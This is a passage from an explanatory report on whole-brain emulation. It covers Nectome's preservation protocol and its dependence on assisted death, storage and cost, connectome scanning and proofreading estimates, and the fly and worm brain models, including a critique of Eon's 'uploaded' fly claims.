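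The closest thing to an outside check on Nectome's newer protocol is a demonstration for Andrew Critch, a co-founder of the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which was considering supporting the company. Song gave a rat heparin, a blood thinner, and then drugs to simulate an assisted death. The team waited five minutes after the rat's heart stopped, to represent the time surgery would take on a person. Washout, fixation and loading took nine hours. The team stored half the brain at −32 °C and put the other half in an oven at 60 °C overnight.

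Critch used a random number generator to pick four slices from each half and took them to a microscopy laboratory in Berkeley. After consulting several neuroscientists, Critch judged the brain traceable, with almost no difference between the hot and cold halves, and recommended a $550,000 investment, which Nectome has since received.

The random choice of slices makes it unlikely that the company showed only its best tissue. But if a local failure had damaged a tenth of the slices, eight random picks would have missed it 43 per cent of the time. A visual check of the whole brain found no gross failures of perfusion, though it could have missed smaller gaps. The test also used a single rat, preserved after a delay well inside the limit. Neither this test nor the pig experiments shows what happens in an old, ill person with damaged arteries. To show that, Nectome would need to preserve a human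 brain within its own time limit and let outsiders examine it.

### Why the time limit leads to assisted death

Song reports completing the surgery on a pig in four and a half minutes. If a human operation took as long, a 12-minute limit would leave about seven and a half minutes for a doctor to confirm death and for the team to begin. That is feasible only if the doctor, surgeon and pumps are already in place, so someone has to know when the death will happen.

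With medical assistance in dying, a terminally ill person takes a lethal drug at an agreed time, so the preservation team can start as soon as a doctor declares death. In many natural deaths, circulation fails gradually and parts of the brain may be dying before the heart stops, so Nectome's 12-minute figure applies only after a quick death.

The law limits what the team can do before death. The person must swallow the drug themselves, and nobody may connect them to the pumps while they are alive. Cooling the patient or giving drugs before death might extend the time limit, but neither would treat the illness. Kalfus and colleagues say that such measures would raise ethical, legal and practical questions.

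An assisted death helps only if the preservation team is present. *Organ donation and brain preservation after assisted dying* describes a woman who died by assisted suicide at home. Because her death counted as non-natural, the police and public prosecutor had to release her body first. Staff cooled it to 0 °C within six hours, but the autopsy did not take place until 20 hours after her death. A sample from the surface at the back of her brain still showed synapses but was also full of small holes.

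Nectome's clients would have to travel to Oregon, where the assisted-death law covers adults who have six months or less to live and can still make the decision themselves. This excludes most people with dementia, who usually lose that ability well before they have six months to live. The arrangement also excludes anyone who objects to assisted death or is too ill to travel. Doctors would have to cooperate too. Formosa Deportiva's *Afterlife* cites a survey of more than 300 US physicians, whose median estimate was a 25.5 per cent chance that preservation could, under the right conditions, retain enough information for revival.

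People who die suddenly, such as from a heart attack or in a road accident, cannot be preserved to this standard, and Nectome offers no emergency service. In the comments on *Less Dead*, Song advised one cryonics member to keep their existing membership and add a term to their life insurance that pays out early after a terminal diagnosis. The payout would cover a planned preservation if there were time for one, with conventional cryonics as the fallback. The same limits apply to volunteers chosen as advisers, since even a wise person's brain can be copied well only if they die slowly enough to plan for it and of something that leaves the brain intact.

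### Slow immersion

A brain that nobody reaches in time can still go into fixative whole, but technicians first have to remove it from the skull, which can damage it. *Brain extraction for fixed tissue banking* (Wolf, Beck and colleagues, 2026) describes removing the brains of 105 donors and records injuries from the saw and the cut edges of the skull. Very soft brains are especially easy to damage. Fixing them inside the skull first makes them firmer but slows the spread of chemicals into the interior.

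During immersion, the fixative soaks inwards while the deeper tissue continues to decay. This is the method's main weakness, and no later step can repair the damage. Brain banks use immersion routinely, but Garrood, Keberle and colleagues (2025) warn in *Evaluating ultrastructural preservation quality in banked brain tissue* that imperfect preservation is common in these banks and makes electron microscope images hard to interpret.

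Once the whole brain is fixed, the remaining steps can be done slowly. In *Aldehyde-based cryopreservation of whole brains*, Garrood, Keberle and colleagues moved fixed human brains through increasingly strong solutions, ending with 50 per cent ethylene glycol (the main ingredient of car antifreeze) and 30 per cent sucrose. CT scans showed that the chemicals took about ten months to spread evenly through a whole brain. When the team froze brains too early, they found what looked like ice damage in the white matter. When the chemicals had enough time to spread, the cells' structure stayed intact through freezing and rewarming. Immersion followed by freezer storage can therefore keep a fixed brain roughly as it was when the fixative reached it, but cannot restore connections that had already decayed.

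### Storage temperature

The rabbit brain that Song preserved for the prize was stored at −135 °C, according to *Aldehyde Stabilized Cryopreserved Rabbit Brain Evaluation Images*. At that temperature the tissue is glass and its molecules barely move, so the claim that it would last for centuries is easy to defend. Nectome plans to store whole bodies at −32 °C, where cryoprotectant keeps the tissue from freezing but the tissue does not turn to glass. The company says a body would last for months at room temperature and for centuries in the cold, and in its preprint it predicts thousands of years.

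The oven test gives some evidence for this. Song estimates, conservatively, that 12 hours at 60 °C is equivalent to a week at room temperature, which means decay slows about 14-fold with 40 degrees of cooling. If the same ratio holds down to −32 °C, the test was equivalent to about seven months in Nectome's storage. The true figure could be much longer, but the claim of centuries depends on chemical reasoning rather than on this result. On the same assumption, about 12 weeks in the oven would cover a century, and the test would cost very little.

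Warmer storage has a practical advantage. An unfixed body in liquid nitrogen starts to decay soon after it thaws, so the nitrogen supply must never fail for long. A fixed body could last for weeks, and probably for months, after its freezer broke, which leaves time to repair the freezer or move the body.

### Price and the survival of the organisation

Sparks Brain Preservation offers fixation to people who have not planned an assisted death, according to its *Services* page. Most of the fee pays for a rapid response anywhere in the continental United States, which currently means flying technicians to a local funeral home. The technicians could rarely arrive within 12 minutes. The prices below include Nectome's pre-sale price, which a prospective buyer reported in March 2026.

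| Organisation | Method | Storage | Price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cryonics Institute | Cryoprotectants alone | −196 °C | $28,000 to $45,000 |
| Sparks Brain Preservation, brain only | Fixation | Varies | $45,000 |
| Sparks Brain Preservation, whole body | Fixation, then cryoprotectant | Freezer | $100,000 |
| Nectome, whole body | Fixation, then cryoprotectant, after a planned death | −32 °C | About $100,000 |

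The price covers storage that may have to last a century or more. If the organisation storing a body has a 1 per cent chance each year of failing with nobody to take over, the body has a 61 per cent chance of lasting 50 years and a 37 per cent chance of lasting 100. At 2 per cent a year, these chances fall to 36 and 13 per cent. Over such periods, the organisation's survival could easily matter more than the choice of chemicals.

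Nectome's answer is to separate preserving people from storing them, as the cryonics organisation Alcor does. Song compares the storage side to a graveyard, which has an endowment, predictable costs and few staff, and so fails less often than a start-up. Clients can also choose in advance whether their body should be cremated or kept preserved by someone else if the company is about to lose control of it. No law yet requires a failing company to transfer its clients safely, but Song expects one eventually if preservation becomes popular. Nectome's Borys Wróbel, quoted in Lifeboat Foundation's *Major leap towards reanimation after death as mammal’s brain preserved*, says clients would have to donate their brain and body for scientific research. The law would therefore probably treat them as donated remains, not as patients.

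Nectome began selling its service well before it could deliver it. By 2018 it had collected more than $200,000 in deposits, according to *MIT Ends Contract With Nectome, the 100% Fatal Brain Freeze Startup* (Korosec, 2018). Sam Altman, now the head of OpenAI, paid $10,000 to join the waiting list. The MIT Media Lab ended a contract with Nectome in 2018, after a magazine report on how the company was promoting its technology.

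Nectome does not appear to have preserved any clients by December 2026. In March it hoped to gain accreditation from the Brain Preservation Foundation and to start preserving clients that year. In May, Hoodline's *Portland brain freezing startup plots leap from pig to people* (2026) reported that the company planned to invite terminally ill volunteers to Oregon within months. *Afterlife* (2026) still says that Nectome does not provide the service. Song's earlier human cases were bodies donated for research.

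## Scanning a brain and tracing its connections

To turn a preserved brain into a connectome, researchers must image it finely enough to see every synapse and then follow each neuron through the images. They have done this for the whole nervous systems of a few small animals, the largest being a fruit fly. In mice and humans, they have mapped only fragments of about a cubic millimetre. The same methods would probably work on a whole human brain, but with today's electron microscopes the imaging would take about 190,000 years of microscope time. Correcting the tracing software's mistakes would take millions of years of human work.

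### From tissue to wiring diagram

An ordinary light microscope cannot separate objects less than about 200 nanometres apart, and the two cells at a synapse are only 20 to 40 nanometres apart. Electron microscopes resolve much finer detail, but only at the surface of a sample or through a very thin slice. Researchers therefore either cut the tissue into slices tens of nanometres thick and image each one, or shave down a block with an ion beam and image each new surface, as Hayworth did for the Brain Preservation Prize. *Local shape descriptors for neuron segmentation* says that the ion beam gives equally fine detail in all three directions but is slower than cutting slices. *Neuronal wiring diagram of an adult brain* says that both approaches yield similar accuracy for fly brains.

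Software then aligns the images into a three-dimensional volume made of voxels, the 3D equivalent of pixels. Large samples must first be cut into slabs, which leaves small gaps. Michał Januszewski of Google Research, quoted in International Business Times' *Scientists Complete Second Full Map Of Fruit Fly Brain*, says his team uses a generative AI model to make the tissue look seamless. This makes tracing easier, but the tissue the model draws across each gap is only a plausible guess.

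The next step is segmentation, which means deciding which voxels belong to which cell. Google's flood-filling networks start at one point and spread outwards to find the rest of the same object. Other programs detect the synapses. Januszewski and Rieger (2026), in *AI-generated synthetic neurons speed up brain mapping*, describe the two kinds of mistake that remain. A split error breaks one neuron into pieces, and a merge error joins pieces of two neurons. Human proofreaders correct both by hand. A single merge error close to a cell body can assign thousands of synapses to the wrong neuron.

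### The connectomes so far

The first connectome, of the roundworm *C. elegans*, appeared in 1986. International Business Times quotes Gerry Rubin, then a graduate student in the laboratory that made it, as saying the team had bought a giant computer for the job. After about two years they realised it was nowhere near powerful enough, so they traced the neurons on photographic prints with coloured markers.

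Mapping the brains of adult flies required better software. *A connectome and analysis of the adult Drosophila central brain* (2020) covered about 25,000 neurons and took more than 50 person-years of proofreading. Live Science's *1st complete map of an insect's brain contains 3,016 neurons* reports on a map of a fly larva's whole brain, and Popular Science's *Scientists mapped every neuron of an adult animal’s brain* reports on one of an adult female fly's.

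| Tissue | Published | Share of the brain | Neurons | Proofreading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Roundworm | 1986 | All | About 300 | Traced by hand |
| Fly larva | 2023 | All | 3,016 | Complete |
| Female fly, brain | 2024 | All | 139,255 | Complete |
| Male fly, brain and nerve cord | 2026 | All | 166,691 | Complete |
| Zebrafish larva | In progress | All | Roughly 100,000 | Under way |
| Mouse, visual cortex | 2025 | 0.2% | About 120,000 | A small fraction |
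| Human, temporal cortex | 2024 | Under 0.0001% | About 16,000 | 104 cells at release |

The largest complete map is of a male fruit fly's central nervous system. To make it, Berg, Beckett and colleagues (2025), in *Sexual dimorphism in the complete connectome*, ran seven ion-beam microscopes for 13 months and imaged 0.082 cubic millimetres of tissue as 160 trillion voxels. Proofreading took an estimated 44 person-years, about one for every 3,800 neurons, compared with one for every 500 in the 2020 project. *Cell* published the final version of the paper, *Sexual dimorphism in the complete Drosophila male central nervous system connectome*, on 3 September 2026. In June 2026, another team published a combined map of a female fly's brain and nerve cord in *Distributed control circuits across a brain-and-cord connectome*.

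Even a complete, proofread map leaves many synapses unassigned. The software detected 312 million receiving sites in the male fly. Berg and colleagues report that 94 per cent of the sending sites belong to a proofread neuron, but only 42 per cent of the receiving sites do. The other receiving sites lie on fragments that nobody has attached to a neuron. Both sides are known for only 40.1 per cent of connections, which is why some reports give the fly over 300 million connections while *A connectomics milestone* (Januszewski and Jain, 2026) gives it 125 million.

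Missing synapses may not matter much when comparing types of neuron, because many cells of the same type can make up for gaps in any one of them. They matter more when emulating an individual, because a model could fill in that person's missing synapses only with guesses based on other brains. Nobody knows what percentage of a person's synapses a scan would need to capture.

The mouse volume has far more errors left to correct. *Functional connectomics spanning multiple areas of mouse visual cortex* (2025) describes more than a million edits made by September 2024, but Zanichelli and colleagues say that these edits thoroughly corrected only a small fraction of the neurons. The next projects aim for 10 cubic millimetres, about 2 per cent of a mouse brain. No whole mouse connectome exists yet, and in September 2026 Januszewski and Jain described Google's mouse project as mapping a portion of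 the brain. They expect a fully proofread zebrafish map first. Their team has also released a preliminary dataset that combines wiring and recorded activity from the same zebrafish larva, which will be useful for testing brain models.

### Expansion microscopy and the identity of molecules

Expansion microscopy enlarges the tissue so that a light microscope can resolve its synapses. Technicians soak a piece of brain in chemicals that form a water-absorbing gel throughout it and anchor its proteins to the gel. They then soften the tissue and add water. The gel swells evenly and pulls the proteins apart while preserving their arrangement. If the tissue becomes 16 times longer in each direction, details 20 nanometres apart end up 320 nanometres apart, far enough for a light microscope to distinguish them. The volume grows 4,096-fold, so a human brain treated this way would fill nearly five cubic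 metres.

Expansion microscopy lets researchers identify more of the molecules present than electron microscopy does. Electron microscope images show the shape and size of a synapse, but different receptors look alike in them. Receptors help determine whether a signal excites or inhibits the receiving cell, how strongly, and for how long. The ion channels in a cell's membrane determine how readily it fires. With expansion microscopy, technicians can add glowing antibodies that each stick to one protein, and Zanichelli and colleagues report that current methods can distinguish about 20 proteins. Electron microscopists can also use antibodies, but usually for only one or two proteins at a time.

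Software can recover some of this information from electron microscope images. For example, Berg and colleagues predicted which neurotransmitter each fly neuron releases. But a model needs much more information. In their review of the field, *Connectomes*, Kyllmann and Keesey (2026) point out that the number of synapses between two neurons does not translate directly into how strongly one affects the other.

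Scanning destroys the tissue, so researchers must decide which proteins to record before they start, and they can't go back for one that later turns out to be essential. Practising on whole mouse brains would reveal some of these omissions, but not those that matter only in humans. The preservation method also limits what they can record, because antibodies tend to bind poorly in tissue fixed with glutaraldehyde, the chemical used in aldehyde-stabilized cryopreservation. Brains preserved that way may therefore yield less molecular information than ordinary laboratory samples.

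### Reducing the work of proofreading

In the human sample, expert reviewers spent over 3.5 hours correcting the tracing of each neuron. At that rate, 86 billion neurons would take 300 billion hours, or about 150 million person-years. This estimate is probably too low, because most axons extended beyond the sample, and following each one to its end would take longer.

In May 2025, Google released PATHFINDER, which automates much of this work. It starts with neurons broken into many small fragments, so that few fragments contain parts of two cells. It then proposes ways to join them, and a classifier checks whether each combined shape looks like a real piece of neuron. The developers trained the classifier on correctly traced axons and on false shapes made by joining unrelated fragments. On axons from mouse cortex, PATHFINDER made about a tenth as many errors as earlier systems.

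The classifier is limited partly by a shortage of correctly traced examples. In *MoGen*, Rieger, Lueckmann and colleagues (2026) trained a generative model on neuron fragments and added the synthetic shapes it produced to the classifier's training set. This removed 4.4 per cent of the remaining errors, which they estimate would save 157 person-years of work on a whole mouse brain.

If 4.4 per cent of the work amounts to 157 person-years, that estimate suggests PATHFINDER leaves about 3,600 person-years in all. Schons says that PATHFINDER allows proofreading of about 67,200 cubic microns of tissue per hour. At that rate, a mouse brain of 500 billion cubic microns would take 7.4 million hours, or about 3,700 person-years, which is close to the first estimate. A human brain has 2,400 times the volume and would need about nine million person-years. That is far less than 150 million, but still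 far more labour than anyone could hire, so a human connectome depends on automating nearly all of the remaining proofreading.

Proofreading seems likely to become more automated. For *Autoproof* (2025), Huang, Katz and colleagues trained a model on corrections people had made to the male fly map. In one type of proofreading task, it could have delivered 90 per cent of the benefit for 20 per cent of the cost. It also automatically attached 200,000 loose fragments to neurons, which would have taken a person four years. But this raised the share of completed connections by only 1.3 percentage points, which suggests that attaching the many small fragments that remain will be slow. *NEURD offers automated proofreading and feature extraction for connectomics* (2025) describes a similar tool for millimetre-scale volumes.

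Protein barcodes let software trace neurons using more than their shape. PRISM, a method from the non-profit E11 Bio (2024), makes each neuron produce its own random combination of proteins, which antibodies then reveal as colours. Twenty such proteins, each either present or absent, would give about a million combinations, so neighbouring neurons would rarely match. When an axon disappears at a damaged spot, software can look for the same combination on the other side. Payne, Sheridan and colleagues (2025), in *E11 Bio Releases PRISM Technology for Self-Correcting Neuron Tracing*, report that this improved tracing in a pilot study of mouse hippocampus. Zanichelli and colleagues call the method unproven at scale.

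A more basic problem with using barcodes for human emulation is that cells must make the proteins while they are alive, so researchers have to deliver the necessary genes well before death. They can do this in a laboratory mouse, but it is too late for anyone whose brain is already in storage. A future volunteer would need gene therapy that reached almost every neuron. Without it, researchers will have to trace human neurons by their natural shapes and molecules.

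### How long a human scan would take

The time needed to scan a brain depends on the brain's volume and the microscope's speed. At a resolution of 10 nanometres, a mouse brain contains 5 × 10¹⁷ voxels. The fastest electron microscopes, which scan with many beams at once, can sustain about 200 million voxels per second. One of them would take about 80 years to scan a mouse brain and about 190,000 years to scan a human brain.

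This figure is optimistic because the same microscopes sometimes run at only half that speed, which would double the time. A 2023 study by the Wellcome Trust, a British research charity, assumed that imaging a mouse brain would take 20 microscopes about five years, or 100 microscope-years. At the same rate, a human brain would take 240,000 microscope-years. The ion-beam microscopes in the male fly project averaged only about 0.7 million voxels per second.

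Expansion microscopy is currently slower. Its most advanced method for tracing every neuron, LICONN, took 6.5 hours to image 0.001 cubic millimetres of original tissue, a rate of about 1.3 cubic millimetres a year. Light-sheet microscopes, which illuminate a whole plane of the sample at once, collect voxels 56 times faster.

| Method | Cubic mm per microscope-year | Mouse (microscope-years) | Human (microscope-years) |
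|---|---|---|---|
| Electron microscopy, many beams | 6.3 | 80 | 190,000 |
| Expansion microscopy today | 1.3 | 370 | 890,000 |
| Expansion microscopy with faster optics | 75 | 7 | 16,000 |

Microscopes have so far reached the speed in the last row only at a coarser resolution than tracing requires. The calculation assumes that they would collect voxels just as quickly from tissue prepared for finer imaging. It also assumes a single pass. If each pass shows about five proteins, recording 20 would take four passes and 64,000 microscope-years. Light-sheet microscopes are fairly simple machines, and 6,400 of them could finish all four passes in ten years.

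The brain would also have to be cut up before expansion, because the chemicals cannot soak evenly through a whole one. Cutting it into one-millimetre cubes would give 1.2 million blocks. An axon running 10 centimetres across the brain would cross about 100 cuts, and the software would have to rejoin it correctly at each. With a 0.1 per cent chance of error per cut, about 10 per cent of such axons would be joined to the wrong partner at least once. Larger blocks would reduce this problem, but they are harder to expand and image.

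X-rays avoid most of the cutting because they pass through thick tissue. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, the SYNAPSE collaboration has reached one cubic millimetre per minute, fast enough to image a human brain in 2.3 years. But its resolution is 300 nanometres, too coarse to show synapses. One theoretical proposal is to expand the tissue before X-raying it. With 16-fold expansion, imaging would take about 780 years of continuous operation even at the 0.2 cubic millimetres per second that SYNAPSE hopes to reach, though many X-ray facilities working in parallel could shorten this.

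### What it would cost

Published estimates of the cost of mapping a mouse brain differ by a factor of more than 70. The Wellcome study put imaging at $200 million to $300 million and proofreading at $7 billion to $21 billion. Schons now thinks expansion microscopy, barcodes and PATHFINDER could reduce the total cost to $100 million. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that the cost per neuron, including all steps, has fallen from $16,500 for the worm to about $100 in recent zebrafish projects. The human figures below are simply the mouse figures multiplied by 2,400, or the cost per neuron multiplied by 86 billion.

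| Estimate | Mouse | Human |
|---|---|---|
| Wellcome, imaging only | $200–300 million | $480–720 billion |
| Wellcome, proofreading only | $7–21 billion | $17–50 trillion |
| Zebrafish cost per neuron | $7 billion | $8.6 trillion |
| Schons, whole project | $100 million | $240 billion |

Scaling the zebrafish cost per neuron up to a mouse brain gives nearly the same total as Wellcome's low estimate, although mouse neurons are larger and harder to trace. Schons's figure looks too low unless barcodes or better software save much more labour than PATHFINDER does. At $20 an hour, the 7.4 million hours of proofreading still needed with PATHFINDER would cost about $150 million, not including microscopes.

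A human scan need not cost 2,400 times as much as a mouse scan, because a project of that size would mass-produce its equipment. Fast light-sheet microscopes cost roughly $200,000 each, so enough of them to finish a single-pass scan in one year would cost about $3 billion, excluding staff, chemicals, tracing and storage. To bring the total to $10 billion, the cost per neuron would have to fall to about 12 cents, about 860 times less than the zebrafish figure. It has fallen 165-fold since the worm, over about 40 years. But most of the remaining cost is proofreading, which AI could make cheaper much faster than microscopes and wet chemistry are likely to improve.

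Storage is a smaller problem. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that the images of one human brain would take up 2 to 2.8 million petabytes at two bytes per voxel. The best compression could reduce this 128-fold, to around 20,000 petabytes. An operator could delete the images after tracing and keep only the much smaller list of connections, but this seems unwise because the brain no longer exists and a later program might detect something the first one missed.

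### Why a living brain cannot be scanned this way

A scanner that worked from outside the head would remove the need to die first, but no known method comes close to the required resolution. An MRI voxel a tenth of a millimetre across, finer than in almost any scan of a living person, would contain about 140,000 synapses, judging by the human cortex sample. The signal from a voxel is proportional to its volume, so shrinking the voxel to 10 nanometres across would make the signal a trillion times weaker. Averaging repeated measurements reduces noise only with the square root of the time spent, so a one-hour scan would have to last 10²⁴ hours to compensate, about eight billion times the age of the universe. Stronger magnets would help somewhat, but not nearly enough.

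Light scatters in tissue, so the usual microscopes for living brains can't image much more than a millimetre deep. X-rays go all the way through, but resolving synapses with them would take at least millions of times the lethal dose. Electrodes detect individual neurons but reach very few. Zanichelli and colleagues report that a single probe in surgical patients recorded up to about 100 neurons at once, for 10 to 20 minutes, and that Neuralink's implant has 1,024 electrodes. Optical methods can record about a million neurons in mice, which is only about 1 per cent of the neurons in a mouse's brain.

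The amount of information in a brain is a less convincing reason to think it can't be extracted without harming the brain. A list of all the connections would take up 1 to 10 petabytes, and an ordinary optical fibre can carry the roughly 2.5 gigabits per second needed to send 10 petabytes in a year. The difficulty is measuring each synapse deep inside a living organ. The synapses would also keep changing during the year.

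The most ambitious proposal for scanning a living brain is to send swarms of microscopic robots through the blood vessels and into the tissue to map its synapses from within. No physical law clearly forbids this, but nobody has built such a robot, and the swarm would have to move among tightly packed cells, power itself and transmit data without overheating the brain. A more modest idea is to use software to correct for the scattering of light. Zanichelli and colleagues suggest combining this with three-photon microscopes, which image deeper than the usual kind, and measuring how much deeper the combination reaches in mice. This might provide better recordings of brain activity to accompany a later scan of the dead brain. For now, the scan requires the person's death, so an expert could not keep working alongside an emulated copy.

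## Turning a wiring map into a working brain model

A connectome cannot run by itself because it only maps which neurons connect to which. A working model also needs equations for how each neuron responds to its inputs, the sign (excitatory or inhibitory) and strength of every connection, and rules for how connections change with learning. With very simple equations, a model of the whole fruit fly brain already reproduces parts of how flies feed and groom. The signs and strengths are still partly guesswork. The largest gap is the learning rules, which nobody has measured well enough to predict how a brain will change over weeks or years.

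### How a model neuron fires

The simplest widely used model of a spiking neuron is the leaky integrate-and-fire neuron. It treats the whole cell as a single point with one voltage, which constantly leaks back towards its resting value. Shiu, Sterne and colleagues (2024), in *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing*, gave every neuron in the fly brain the same two equations:

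τₘ dv/dt = v₀ − v + g

τₛ dg/dt = −g

Here v is the neuron's voltage, v₀ is its resting voltage of −52 millivolts (mV), and g is the input from its synapses, also in mV. The constant τₘ, 20 milliseconds, sets how quickly the voltage leaks back to rest, and τₛ, 5 milliseconds, sets how quickly the input fades. When an upstream neuron fires, g changes by s × n × 0.275 mV after a delay of 1.8 milliseconds, where n is the number of synapses between the two cells and s is +1 if they excite and −1 if they inhibit. The neuron fires if v rises above −45 mV. Then v returns to −52 mV, g returns to zero, and input has no effect on the neuron for 2.2 milliseconds.

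Suppose neuron A makes 100 excitatory synapses onto neuron B, which is at rest. When A's spike arrives, B's g jumps to 27.5 mV. This input fades too quickly for v to rise by that much, so v rises by only 4.3 mV, peaking at −47.7 mV about 9 milliseconds later, and B doesn't fire. If a second spike arrives 5 milliseconds after the first, their effects add up and B fires 2.8 milliseconds later. If the second spike arrives 30 milliseconds after the first, most of the first spike's effect has leaked away, and v peaks at −46.3 mV, just short of the threshold.

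A would need 162 synapses onto B to make it fire with a single spike. Connections that large are rare. In the fly map that Minnick, Gonzalez-Ferrer and colleagues (2026) used in *Sensorimotor behavior from an untrained brain-and-nerve-cord connectome*, the average connection has three synapses, so a neuron normally fires only when many others drive it at about the same time.

Hodgkin–Huxley models, named after the two physiologists who published the first one in 1952, replace the threshold and reset with the physical cause of the spike:

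C dv/dt = I − Σ Gₖpₖ(v − Eₖ)

C is the membrane's capacity to store charge, and I is the current coming in from synapses. The sum is over the types k of ion channel, which are pores that let charged atoms through the membrane. Gₖ is how well current would flow if every channel of that type were open, pₖ is the fraction that are open, and Eₖ is the voltage at which no net current flows through them. Further equations make pₖ depend on voltage and time. When the voltage rises, sodium channels open and let in positive charge, which raises the voltage further. Slower potassium channels then open and bring it back down.

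Such a model can reproduce neurons that fire in bursts or whose firing slows under sustained input, and the effect of a drug that blocks one type of channel. Modellers can also divide the neuron into compartments, so that a synapse at the tip of a dendrite acts differently from one near the cell body. But each type of channel adds numbers that someone has to measure, and a connectome contains none of them.

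### What the wiring leaves open

The connectome supplies n, the number of synapses, but not the sign s. In the fly, software predicts the sign from the appearance of each neuron's synapses, and it is sometimes wrong. Two neurons called APL normally inhibit the cells that encode odours, but the software predicted that they release an excitatory transmitter, so they excite those cells in Minnick and colleagues' model.

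Synapse strength is harder to get right. Shiu and colleagues multiplied every synapse count by the same 0.275 mV, although real synapses differ in size, receptors and position on the dendrite. Mineault (2026), in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, adds that the map omits the delay at each synapse and the electrical properties of each neuron.

Some signals pass between cells through direct electrical contacts called gap junctions instead of chemical synapses, and connectomes often miss these contacts. The fly's giant fibre, a neuron that triggers its escape jump, has only 13 chemical synapses onto the motor neuron for the jumping muscle. In Minnick and colleagues' model, these synapses were too weak to make the motor neuron fire. It fired once the researchers added an electrical connection equivalent to about 104 synapses on each side.

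Neuromodulators are chemicals that change how groups of neurons respond, often without passing through a particular synapse. Worms rely on them heavily. Zanichelli and colleagues describe an experiment that stimulated neurons in the worm's head and measured how signals travelled between 23,433 pairs. The signals often took different routes from those expected from the wiring, because of chemicals released outside synapses. Glia can also alter how neurons behave, and nobody knows how much of their activity an emulation needs to include.

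Recordings of a living brain can supply some of the missing parameters. Modellers adjust the parameters until the model's activity matches the recording, then check the model against recordings they held back. But many different settings can fit the same data. If neurons A and B always fire together just before C does, a recording cannot show which of them drives C, but stimulating A alone can. An hour of experiments that stimulate neurons is therefore more useful than an hour of passive recording.

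Molecular labels are the other source, and nearly the only one for a preserved human brain with no recordings. If a scan showed which receptors and channels each cell had, researchers could look up how cells of that kind usually behave. They would first have to build the table in animals where they can record activity and then map the same brain. Zanichelli and colleagues recommend doing this in worms, zebrafish larvae and flies. It is unknown whether a table built from these animals would work for human neurons, so researchers would probably have to fill some gaps using human tissue cultures.

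### Models of the worm

Researchers have had the worm's connectome since 1986 but still have no faithful emulation of the worm. Most of its neurons appear to send graded signals rather than spikes. These signals depend on details of the neurons' ion channels that the wiring does not show and that researchers have measured in only a few cells.

OpenWorm, a volunteer project started in 2011, modelled the worm from its ion channels up to its muscles and achieved basic crawling. In the version that Zanichelli and colleagues describe, signals travel from the neurons to the body but not back, so the model worm cannot respond to sensory input.

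BAAIWorm, published in 2024, simulates the feedback loop between a worm's brain, body and surroundings. It models 136 of the worm's 300 neurons, each divided into many compartments, with 14 types of ion channel, and connects them to a body with 96 muscles. The team checked five of the model neurons against electrical recordings from real ones, then tuned the synapses until activity across the network resembled that of real worms. The model worm moves towards an attractive chemical in a realistic zigzag, and moves badly if the modellers remove its synapses or gap junctions.

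This is a real advance, but other connection strengths might have produced the right activity too. The model also covers less than half of the nervous system and one kind of behaviour, and it cannot learn.

### The fly brain model

Shiu and colleagues' model covers 127,400 fly neurons. Its only free parameter is synaptic strength, which they set to 0.275 mV per synapse so that activating the sugar-sensing neurons would make a motor neuron called MN9 fire. MN9 lifts part of the proboscis, the fly's feeding tube. The other parameters came from the connectome, the predicted transmitters or earlier research.

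The team fitted one number in the model to the sugar response, so that response is weak evidence by itself. As a control, they shuffled the connection weights, and sugar then activated MN9 in only 1 of 100 simulations, compared with all of them when the weights were correct. They then tested a larger set of predictions by activating 106 types of neuron one at a time, in the model and with light in living flies. The model predicted that 11 types would move the proboscis, and 10 did. Of the 95 types it predicted would have no effect, four moved the proboscis.

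In total, 101 of the 106 predictions were correct, or 95 per cent, a figure that later publicity repeated. Only 14 types moved the proboscis at all, so predicting "no effect" every time would have scored 87 per cent. It is more impressive that the model found 10 of those 14 with only one false alarm, using almost nothing but wiring.

The model's failures also point to what it leaves out. Every neuron in the model is silent until something drives it. One cell type, Phantom, probably works by inhibiting a neuron that inhibits feeding, but in the model that neuron is already silent, so inhibiting it has no effect. Another type, Usnea, seems to depend on a neuromodulator that the model doesn't include.

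### Eon's embodied fly

In March 2026, Eon Systems, a San Francisco company where Shiu now works, released a video of a virtual fly walking, rubbing its front legs together and drinking. The company had connected the 2024 brain model to NeuroMechFly, an existing physical simulation of a fly's body. Futurism's *Researchers Upload Fly's Brain to Matrix, Let It Control Virtual Body* quotes Eon co-founder Alex Wissner-Gross calling the result the "world's first embodiment of a whole-brain emulation that produces multiple behaviors". The company also said it had "uploaded" a fly.

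The main objection is about how the brain model was linked to the body. The model had no nerve cord, the part of a fly's nervous system that controls its legs. Aurelia Song of Nectome, who co-founded and advises Eon, explained in the comments on *Less Dead* that the software estimates which way the brain is trying to move and steers the body that way, much as a player controls a video-game character. Song called the result a "partial upload".

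Other commenters there pointed out that the leg movements for walking and grooming were already built into NeuroMechFly, although Eon's front page said the fly had no hand-coded behaviours. The body can walk without a brain model, so we can learn little about the brain model from a video of it walking. *No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet* asks whether the model showed known signs of working memory, such as the ring of neurons that tracks which way a fly is facing. The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly* noted that Eon had not released the code that connected the brain model to the body.

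Two weeks later, a team led by Bing Wen Brunton at the University of Washington connected a worm's connectome to a fly's body and trained the combination to move like a fly. The Transmitter's *digital sphinx raises questions about connectome models* reports that this worked, even though worms have no legs. Eon says it did not use this kind of training, so the demonstration does not directly refute its result, but it does show that lifelike movement can come entirely from whatever connects the brain to the body. Janelia's *Artificial intelligence brings a virtual fly to life* describes an even more realistic virtual fly, controlled by an ordinary neural network trained to imitate real flies.

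Eon's own account, *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026), is more careful, describing the fly as a work in progress and crediting the earlier models. The brain model leaves out synaptic change, neuromodulators and differences in electrical properties between neurons. "Upload" is the wrong word because it normally means a copy of an individual, and nobody has shown that the model holds anything the original fly had learned.

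In October, Minnick and colleagues ran a better-controlled experiment. They built a model of 172,433 neurons from a map that includes the nerve cord, kept Shiu's parameters and put the model in the same virtual body. Across nine arenas, it reached 95 per cent of the odour sources. A control network with the same number of connections per neuron but different partners reached 18 per cent, so the navigation depended on the measured wiring.

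However, the wiring contributed less than this suggests. A hand-written rule calculated which way to turn from the difference in smell between left and right. The brain model supplied only one number to that rule, a measure of how attractive the smell was. When the researchers deleted the mushroom body, the region that produces this number, the fly stopped finding food. When they fixed the number at about its normal value, the fly found every source again, even without the region. The brain model therefore produced a correct value for the smell, but the hand-written rule determined the route.

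### Larger models with inferred wiring

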